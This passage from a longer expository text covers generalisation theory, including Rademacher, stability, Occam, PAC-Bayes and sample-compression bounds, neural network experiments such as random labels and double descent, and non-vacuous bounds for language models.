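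We bound the average by using the ghost sample again. The average largest gap is at most the average largest difference between a rule's error rates on the ghost sample and the real one. The $i$-th real case and the $i$-th ghost case come from the same distribution, so swapping them on the toss of a coin doesn't change the average. Each toss puts a random sign in front of that pair's difference. Separating the two samples then bounds the average by two equal terms that add up to $\mathfrak{R}_n$.

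For the rule "forecast rain when the pressure is below $t$" and 100 days with different pressures, the complexity is 0.15, because the best threshold agrees with about 57 or 58 of 100 coin tosses on average. At 95% confidence the margin is $0.15+0.12=0.27$, compared with 0.33 from Vapnik's bound. If the barometer shows only "high" or "low", each on half of the days, the VC dimension is still 1, but the complexity falls to about 0.10 and the margin to 0.22, because the class has fewer ways to fit noise on these inputs.

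The definition averages over an unknown distribution, but McDiarmid's inequality also shows that one sample and one set of tosses are enough to estimate the complexity. For 1,000 cases, the estimate is within 0.09 of the true value with 95% confidence. The bound remains valid if we replace the true complexity with the complexity on the observed inputs and multiply the last term by three.

Finding the rule that fits the tosses best is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes. If the search misses that rule, the estimate of complexity is too low. Bartlett and Mendelson avoid this problem by bounding the complexity of large classes in terms of simpler ones. For instance, the set of all weighted averages of rules from a class has the same complexity as the class itself. A method that takes a vote among thousands of simple rules therefore has no larger a complexity term than a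 single simple rule, provided we count narrow wins in the vote as errors on the sample.

Rademacher bounds are never much worse than VC bounds, since the Rademacher complexity is at most of order $\sqrt{h/n}$ for a class of VC dimension $h$. They are vacuous for a class that can fit any labels on the observed inputs, because its complexity is 1.

### Algorithmic stability

An algorithm that searches a huge class may still generalise if no single example has much influence on the result. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned this idea into a bound. An algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss of the trained rule by at most $\beta$ on every possible case. Replacing an example is the same as removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most $2\beta$. For losses between 0 and 1,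 the trained rule $f$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\beta+(4n\beta+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof compares two tests on the same fresh case. In the first, the algorithm is trained on $n$ examples that don't include the case. In the second, the case replaces one of those examples and the algorithm is trained again. On average, the first test gives the risk and the second gives the empirical risk. The two training sets differ in one example, so the two losses differ by at most $2\beta$, and the average gap between risk and empirical risk is also at most $2\beta$. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most $4\beta+1/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality then gives the remaining term.

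Suppose, for example, that we record what fraction of each day was rainy and predict tomorrow's fraction by the average so far. The loss is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. Removing one of the $n$ days changes the average by at most $1/n$, so $\beta=1/n$. With 95% confidence, the margin is 0.20 for 1,000 days and 0.06 for 10,000 days. If $\beta$ shrank only like $1/\sqrt n$, the term with $4n\beta$ would not shrink as $n$ grows.

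Regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated rules to the empirical risk, is a standard way to obtain this rate. One form of support vector machine minimises the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of its weight vector. If the inputs have length at most 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that $\beta\le 1/(2\lambda n)$ for the machine's numerical output, whose sign is the predicted label. The dimension of the space does not appear. Their bound adds a margin of

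$$\frac{1}{\lambda n}+\left(1+\frac2\lambda\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to a softened error rate on the sample, which counts an output on the correct side of zero as a partial error when its size is below 1. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.04 for $\lambda=1$, 0.26 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.47 for $\lambda=0.01$. The strongest penalty isn't the best choice, however. For $\lambda=1$ it keeps every output between −0.5 and 0.5, so the softened error rate is at least 0.5 even if every label is correct.

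Stability can also give guarantees when the VC dimension is infinite. The nearest-neighbour method labels a new case by a majority vote among the $k$ most similar training examples. Removing one of the $n$ training examples can affect the vote only if it is among those $k$, which has probability at most $k/n$. This form of stability is weaker than uniform stability because it limits the change on average, not on every case. It still gives a bound based on the leave-one-out error, which is the error rate when each example is predicted from all the others. With five neighbours, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the risk is at most 0.15 above the leave-one-out error.

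Uniform stability is a strict condition. If an algorithm outputs yes or no and is scored by 0–1 loss, a single changed prediction makes $\beta=1$, so only an algorithm that ignores its data has a smaller $\beta$. The support vector bound therefore uses the numerical output. Plain empirical risk minimisation is not uniformly stable either, even with only two rules to choose from. If their training errors are nearly equal, one example can decide which is chosen, and the two may disagree completely on some new case. Yet the finite-class bound gives a very small margin for two rules, so stability is only one of the reasons an algorithm may generalise.

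### Occam bounds

The bound for $N$ candidates gave each of them an equal share $\delta/N$ of the permitted failure probability. The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, we can give each candidate $f$ a weight $p(f)$, with weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of $\delta p(f)$. The probabilities still add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate satisfies

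$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{p(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The list of candidates can now be infinite. The bound limits the risk only from above, so its margins are slightly smaller than those of a two-sided bound with the same confidence.

When the developer tests 1,000 trios on 400 questions, equal weights give every trio a margin of 0.111. If the developer expects the default trio to win, they can give it half of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other 999. The default trio's margin then drops to 0.068, while the margin for each of the others rises only to 0.115. Bousquet's 2003 lectures on statistical learning theory summarise this as "Good p means good bound", where p stands for the weights.

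We can also get the weights from a code. If every rule $f$ has a description of $L(f)$ bits and no description is the beginning of another, the weights $2^{-L(f)}$ add up to at most 1, and $\ln\frac{1}{p(f)}$ becomes $L(f)\ln 2$. For 400 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.11 for a ten-bit description and 0.30 for a hundred-bit one.

These bounds are named after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. They work because there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the sample well by luck. They don't require simple rules to be more likely to be true. A description's length depends on the code, and anyone may use a different code if they choose it before seeing the data.

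This helps the panel because nobody can list in advance every persona they might write, a problem that uniform convergence left open. Langford doesn't specify a hypothesis class, because these results don't depend on one. A code for arbitrary text covers every persona that anyone could type, but the bound may then require many questions. At eight bits per character, a persona of 400 characters takes 3,200 bits, and a margin of 0.2 would require about 28,000 questions. A code with short descriptions for common phrases would reduce that number.

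### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound doesn't help with a rule that has a continuous parameter, such as the pressure threshold $t$. If we spread the weight evenly over all pressures between 950 and 1,050 hectopascals, each value has weight zero and an infinite margin. But we don't need an exact threshold. A range of thresholds that all work well has positive weight, and we could draw a threshold from that range whenever we need a forecast.

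PAC-Bayes bounds apply to such randomised choices. Alquier (2021) traces them to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and McAllester in 1998. They involve two probability distributions over rules. The prior $P$ is fixed without looking at the sample. The posterior $Q$ may depend on the sample in any way, and we make each prediction by drawing a rule from $Q$. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

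$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}\right],$$

which is zero if $Q=P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on rules that had little prior weight. A common form of the theorem, with better constants than McAllester's original, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, all posteriors $Q$ simultaneously satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[R(f)]\le\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[\hat R(f)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

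The proof starts with a single rule. If $g(f)=R(f)-\hat R(f)$ is its gap, then $e^{2n\,g(f)^2}$ averages at most $2\sqrt n$ over all possible samples. This holds for every rule, so it also holds on average for a rule drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples, the average of $e^{2n\,g(f)^2}$ over $P$ is therefore at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$. The last step moves from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $u$ of the rules,

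$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[u]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}[e^{u}].$$

Setting $u=2n\,g^2$ bounds the average squared gap under $Q$, and taking the square root gives the theorem.

In the pressure example, let $Q$ be uniform over a range of five hectopascals, one twentieth of the prior's range. The divergence is then $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. With 1,000 days and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.07, and it holds even if we pick the range after seeing the data.

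If $Q$ puts all its weight on one rule $f$, the divergence is $\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}$ and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes the Occam bound, apart from the extra term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which is there because the PAC-Bayes bound covers all posteriors at once. With 1,000 equally weighted trios and 400 questions, this term raises the margin for a single trio from 0.111 to 0.130. If the developer instead draws a trio at random for each question from the best 100, the divergence falls from $\ln 1000$ to $\ln 10$ and the margin falls to 0.106. Drawing at random is worthwhile if the hundred trios are nearly as good as the best one.

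Many people would rather not use a system that picks its rule at random. Dekel and Dvijotham write in *PAC-Bayes Analysis* that bounds can also be derived for deterministic rules. One simple way is to take a majority vote weighted by $Q$. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the weight is on rules that are wrong, so the risk of the vote is at most twice the average risk under $Q$. This argument can't show that the vote is better than the average rule, though in practice it often is.

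### Choosing a prior

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every i.i.d. distribution, even if the prior $P$ reflects wrong expectations about the problem. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the prior is a statement of belief, and a bad one can lead to wrong conclusions. The PAC-Bayes proof uses only the fact that $P$ does not depend on the sample, which lets us average over samples for each rule separately and then average over rules. It does not assume that good rules have high prior weight. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, wanted to combine a prior that can encode what one expects of the problem with a guarantee that does not depend on that expectation being right.

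A poor prior makes the divergence larger and so loosens the bound. If the winning trio had a prior weight of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the margin of 0.130 would become 0.160. With a weight of one in $10^{30}$, it would be 0.31. If the prior gives the chosen rule no weight, the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous but still true.

Choosing the prior after looking at the sample makes the bound false. If we see the results and then put all the prior's weight on the luckiest of the 1,000 coin-tossing forecasters, the Occam bound becomes Hoeffding's inequality for that forecaster, and that inequality fails, as before.

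The prior can depend on data that are not used to compute the bound. The developer could use 200 of the 400 questions to find the best trio, put all the prior weight on it, and compute the bound from the remaining 200, which is a held-out test. The Occam margin is then 0.087, better than the 0.111 obtained by using all 400 questions for both purposes, although a trio chosen on fewer questions may be slightly worse. The developer could instead keep some prior weight on other trios, so that the remaining 200 questions can still influence the choice.

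### Sample compression

A description of a rule can also refer to the training examples. Suppose the correct rule labels points positive inside some rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides and negative outside it. The smallest rectangle around the positive examples fits the whole sample, and at most four of those examples, one for each side, are enough to reconstruct it. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986.

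Once we fix which four positions in the sample to keep, the other examples aren't used to build the rule, so they serve as a test set. We then add up the failure probabilities over all choices of positions, as in the Occam bound. With 1,000 examples there are about 42 billion ways to choose at most four. For any one choice, a rule with a risk above 2.8% is so unlikely to get all of the remaining examples right, of which there are at least 996, that even multiplying the probability by 42 billion leaves it below 5%. The rectangle's risk is therefore at most 2.8% with 95% confidence.

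Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension $h$ has a compression scheme whose size depends only on $h$. In 1995 Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to $h$ is enough. Moran and Yehudayoff, in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, answered the original question with a scheme of size exponential in $h$. In November 2026 Cai and colleagues proved that a polynomial size is enough, with order $h^2\log^2 h$ examples and a smaller number of extra bits. A system of several AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. The scheme rebuilds the rule as a weighted vote of members of the class. Some of the stored examples determine which members vote, and others determine the weights.

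This settles the polynomial version of the conjecture. Chernikov (2026) cites the new result in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* and notes that Floyd and Warmuth's linear version "remains open". The constants in the new proof are in the billions even for $h=1$, so the small schemes known for particular classes, such as rectangles, are much more useful for an actual sample.

### The source of the data

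Like the VC bounds, all of these assume that training and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The Rademacher proof relies on this to swap real cases with ghost cases, and the stability proof to swap a training example with a fresh one. The Occam bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate, and the PAC-Bayes proof uses a similar argument for $e^{2n\,g(f)^2}$. Sample compression treats the examples left out of the description as fresh draws. A better prior or a more stable algorithm does not make these bounds apply if future cases come from a different distribution.

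For a panel of agents, a prior over trios is a distribution over choices the developer might make, though it is easily mistaken for a population of personas. The guarantee concerns the questions, because those are what the developer sampled. The margin of 0.106 for trios drawn from the best 100 therefore doesn't cover trios that another team writes, even if the prior gave those trios a lot of weight.

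## Experiments that tested the theory on neural networks

A neural network computes its output in several layers, using a large number of adjustable weights. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little to reduce the loss on a few training examples. Image classifiers that do well on new images often have many more weights than training examples, so Vapnik's bound is vacuous for them. The training method might still use only a small part of the hypothesis class, and a bound for that part could then explain why the classifiers do well.

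### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope by training standard networks on labels that contain nothing to learn. CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random class and trained with the same settings as before. They did the same with ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. These are the results for two versions of the Inception network:

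| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorised the random labels, and training took only a few times longer than with the true labels. They also fitted images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

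On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap is 14 percentage points for the true labels and 90 for the random ones. Any bound that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of images has to cover both cases, so it must allow a gap of 90 points. Such a bound can be valid, but it can't explain why the gap is 14 points for the true labels. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions fits random labels, and here it is close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability has to hold for every training set, whatever its labels.

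The theorems are consistent with these experimental results. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that an algorithm may generalise well on a particular distribution even if its hypothesis class is too rich for a guarantee that covers every distribution.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can memorise any outputs for $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. The first $d$ weights project the inputs onto different points on a line. Each of the $n$ hidden units switches on just before one of these points. The output weights can then be chosen from left to right, each correcting the total at its own unit's point without changing the total at earlier points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 weights are enough to memorise the whole training set, while the Inception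 network in the table has 1.65 million.

Regularisation helps networks generalise, but most of the generalisation happens without it. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks in the table without regularisation. Adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, regularisation raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

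### Bounds that use the trained weights

A bound can differ between true and random labels if it depends on the trained weights. After 2016, several researchers derived such bounds from quantities like the distance between the initial and final weights, or the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed two of these bounds for five-layer networks trained on different numbers of handwritten digits. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the norms grew with the number of examples. At these rates, sixteen times as much data divides the test error by about 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. The networks learned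 from one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

They then constructed a case where uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound, whatever class is chosen. Each input combines a signal $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, with a noise vector $z$. The noise has $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, which gives it signal weights $2nu$ and noise weights $\sum_i y_i z_i$.

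On a new input, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2yu=4y$ to the output. The noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1, so the output almost always has the right sign. The weights also include each training example's own noise, which adds about $32y$ to that example's output, bringing it to about $36y$.

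If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the output for each altered example is about $4y-32y=-28y$, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample was just as likely to occur as the original one.

A uniform convergence bound must hold for every classifier in the class on every sample, except for a small fraction $\delta$ of the samples. That fraction is too small to include a member of every pair of mirror-image samples, so both members of some pair remain. The classifier trained on one member misclassifies every point in the other, although its risk is close to zero. The bound must therefore be close to 1. This is true even if we restrict the class to the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the remaining samples, and all of those classifiers have a very small risk.

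Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network did well on new points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of the moved points wrong, even when there were 60,000.

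Their result shows only that a method of proof fails in the cases they constructed. It covers two-sided bounds, which also limit how much worse a classifier may look on a sample than it really is, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in these cases too. It doesn't cover networks trained with explicit regularisation. Considering only predictors that fit the given sample perfectly also avoids the mirror-image problem, because the bad classifier does not fit the mirror-image sample. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) applies uniform convergence to such predictors and obtains useful guarantees for linear regression.

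### Forty measures of complexity

A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly, with smaller values for those that generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues checked this for 40 measures of complexity in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three choices for each, which gave $3^7=2{,}187$ networks for CIFAR-10. They trained the networks to about the same training loss to keep differences in fit from affecting the comparison. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

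The basic score is Kendall's rank correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the measure is larger for the network with the larger gap, and −1 if it is smaller. The average over all pairs is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 if the measure is unrelated to the gap.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
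| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 |
| True gap plus a little random noise | 0.71 |

The first three measures tend to rank the networks in the wrong order. For example, the VC dimension increases with depth, but deeper networks had smaller gaps. These correlations show that the measures are poor predictors, but they don't disprove the bounds. Error can't exceed 100%, so a bound of 200% for one network and 300% for another is true whichever network does better.

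Sharpness measures how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. The best version measures how far the weights can move in the most damaging direction, relative to their size, before the training error exceeds 10%. If they can move a long way, the solution is flat. A correlation of 0.48 means the measure orders about 74% of the pairs correctly.

Part of such a correlation can be spurious. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that only detects a network's depth, which would score 0.36 on the basic score but only 0.11 on a stricter one that changes one setting at a time. The best sharpness measure still scores 0.52 on the stricter one. A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), was less encouraging. It tested 24 measures on two image data sets, and each measure always predicted the direction of the change wrongly in at least one experimental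 condition.

### Double descent

Structural risk minimisation assumes that test error falls and then rises as the model class grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that this U-shaped curve is often the first part of a longer one. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond the threshold it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent and found it in neural networks and in ensembles of decision trees.

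Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show how the curve arises when one fits a smooth function from $n$ noisy points with a sum of $p$ Legendre polynomials, one of each degree. When $p$ is small, the sum can't follow the function. When $p=n$, only one choice of coefficients makes the sum pass through all the points, noise included, and the sum usually swings wildly between the points. When $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many choices do, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. High-degree polynomials need larger coefficients for the same effect, so this solution fits as much as possible with low degrees and uses high degrees for the rest. Adding parameters gives it more ways to absorb the noise with small coefficients.

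In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern image networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one of their experiments, in which they made 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong and trained networks for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Error could fall, rise and fall again as the network grew, and also as a single network trained for longer. More training data sometimes made the result worse, because a network well beyond the threshold for the smaller dataset was right at the threshold for the larger one. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that extra data can have the same effect on a linear model.

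A network can fit every label without showing the second descent in test loss. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest learned only the correctly labelled images during its first 100 passes through the training data. From then until about pass 7,000, it also learned the wrong labels and its test loss rose. After that, the loss fell again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the correct and wrong labels about as well as the largest did, but their test loss did not fall again, even after a million passes.

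Double descent refutes the rule of thumb that a model which fits its training data perfectly is too large. It doesn't contradict any bound, because an upper bound on the error can rise while the error itself falls. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) cites related work on linear models from as early as 1989. The effect is also less universal than the curve suggests. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that for several of the simpler methods the error curve is U-shaped again if one counts effective parameters, though Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this leaves out deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that the effect is not expected with common practices such as stopping training early, which may be why studies of how language models improve with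 size generally don't show it.

### Benign overfitting

If some labels are wrong or unpredictable, even the best possible classifier has a risk $q>0$. A classifier that fits every training label has an empirical risk of zero, so the gap between its risk and its empirical risk is at least $q$, however large the sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that no valid bound on the gap can then shrink to zero. The classifier's risk may still be close to $q$, which is called benign overfitting. For linear regression, one can calculate when this happens.

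*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions for benign overfitting in terms of how much the inputs vary in different directions. Roughly, the signal should lie in a few directions with large variance, and the remaining variance should be spread over many more weak directions than there are examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, one strong direction with variance 1, and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001 each. The smallest-norm solution fits every noisy label by making tiny adjustments in the weak directions. A new input hardly overlaps with these adjustments, so the memorised noise adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error. The coefficient in the strong direction also comes out about 1% too small.

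Lavie and colleagues call overfitting tempered when it does moderate harm and catastrophic when it ruins the predictions. The outcome depends on the data as well as the model. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that changing from Gaussian to non-Gaussian inputs can make a large difference, even with the same method.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these results are neither specific to neural networks nor beyond existing theory. Wilson's first example is a polynomial of degree 150. Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty

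$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. High powers are allowed but expensive. If the points lie on a line, the model returns a line, and if they are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit them perfectly. Wilson calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on the class. A Gaussian process, an older kind of model with a preference for smooth functions, reproduces the experiment with partly random labels. It fits all the CIFAR-10 labels, and its test accuracy declines steadily as more of them are wrong.

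Wilson agrees that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain such behaviour, and instead uses Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on the rule that training found rather than on the size of the class. These bounds also meet a criterion that Zhang and colleagues proposed, that a good measure must distinguish true labels from random ones. A network that fits the labels can be used to recover them all from the images, so for random labels in ten classes, its description must have about $50{,}000\times\log_2 10\approx166{,}000$ bits on average. The Occam margin for 50,000 examples is then about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. True labels have regularities, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description, and researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds in this way.

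For double descent, Wilson uses the effective dimensionality

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ measure how sharply the training loss curves in different directions around the solution, and $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number. Directions with $\lambda_i$ much larger than $\alpha$ count almost fully, and flat ones hardly count. In both an image network and a linear model, the resulting count rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell together with the test error, even though the number of parameters kept growing. Wilson attributes this to flat solutions taking up a growing share of the possible weight settings in larger networks, which makes them easier to find in training. As evidence, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalised about as well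 as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, so the bias of stochastic gradient descent towards certain solutions can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson and others have changed what "simple" means. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and a theorem links it to a small gap between training and test error for any data distribution. In the new explanations, an individual solution counts as simple if it is smooth, has a small norm or has a short description. Each of these depends on a choice of language, just as a description's length depends on the code. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of individual models.

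Zhang and colleagues found an example of this dependence. They fitted a training set of handwritten digits perfectly with the smallest-norm solution of a linear method, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first transformed the images with a standard filter, the test error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The better solution was less simple by this measure because the filter had changed the scale of the norm.

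Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only if some rule that fits the data is also short in a code chosen beforehand, and that whether such a rule exists depends on the data. Sampling cases i.i.d. doesn't ensure that one does. Wilson's explanation is that real-world data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks are biased towards them, but Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and others in which the usual bias of networks suits images but not tabular data.

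The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Occam bound guarantees a small gap between training and test error once training has found a simple rule, but it doesn't explain why training finds one for photographs of frogs. The objection therefore applies to simplicity as a complete explanation of why networks succeed, and much less to measuring the simplicity of a trained network.

The number of parameters is a poor substitute for that measurement. Lavie and colleagues varied the number of polynomials and the strength of the preference for low degrees, and averaged the test error over three target functions. Below the interpolation threshold, the number of polynomials strongly affected the error and the preference had no effect. Well above it, the number had hardly any effect, while the preference could raise or lower the error. For large networks, the simplicity of the solution is therefore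 a more promising predictor than the number of parameters, if researchers choose how to measure it before seeing the data. None of the measures that Jiang and colleagues tested is reliable enough to replace a held-out test.

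## Guarantees computed for language models and prompts

The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds are small when training finds a rule with a short description, even if the network has millions of weights. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes theory to compute the first non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. Their network was stochastic, with weights drawn at random from the posterior. Later researchers compressed trained image classifiers and counted the bits needed to describe them.

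A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. The usual loss is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Neighbouring tokens also depend on one another, and language models have far more weights than image classifiers.

### Whole documents as cases

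Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models trained from scratch. They limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so if it guesses at random 10% of the time, every token has a probability of at least one in 500,000 and a loss of at most about 19 bits. To get independent cases, they counted each document as one case and averaged the loss over its tokens.

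They also needed a short description of the trained model. They started from random weights, which anyone can reproduce from a seed, and allowed only changes that a short list of numbers determines. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels and counted the bits. The results for the 124-million-weight GPT-2, trained on a collection of web pages, were:

| Quantity | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
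| Next token is not the model's first guess | 96.41% | 99.99% |
| Next token is not among its first 10 guesses | 77.90% | 99.98% |
| Next token is not among its first 100 guesses | 58.34% | 99.80% |
| Loss in bits per token | 12.12 | 15.62 |

These guarantees are real but weak, and they apply to a poor model. The compressed model's loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2, and its sentences were often ungrammatical. The bound for the ordinary GPT-2 was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. Network size made little difference to the bound, which was between 11.95 and 12.10 bits for four larger models with up to 849 million weights. The structure of the text mattered more, since the bound on the first guess became vacuous when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence.

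### Single tokens as cases

A training set has far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens as data points even though they depend on one another. Given all the earlier tokens, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value is zero on average. A running sum of these differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality bounds it much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms.

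Using tokens rather than documents as the cases makes the bound much tighter, as a rough calculation for LLaMA2-70B shows. The model has 70 billion weights, so at two bits per weight its description is 140 billion bits long. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the Occam bound is about 0.20, compared with about 70 for ten million documents. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the margin with tokens is 3.6 bits per token, while guessing at random from the model's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 15 bits. Rounding the finished weights to between two and four bits was enough to give non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, with no change to its training. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in practical use.

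The bound covers less than the document-level one. It limits the expected loss when the next token is drawn afresh after each context in the training set, but not the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often very uncertain, for instance at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well just by remembering what came next. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 98% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But larger GPT-2 models are better by almost any measure, so a correlation within this one family is weak evidence about new contexts.

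### Requential coding

Model developers often train on about 20 tokens per weight, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a sharper token-level bound and applied it to such models. For a description of $L$ bits, $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, it adds a margin of

$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{L\ln 2}{D},$$

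to the training loss. The loss here is in nats, which use natural logarithms, so one nat is about 1.44 bits. The term $\Sigma$ depends on how much the loss varies, and in practice it approaches a constant as models grow.

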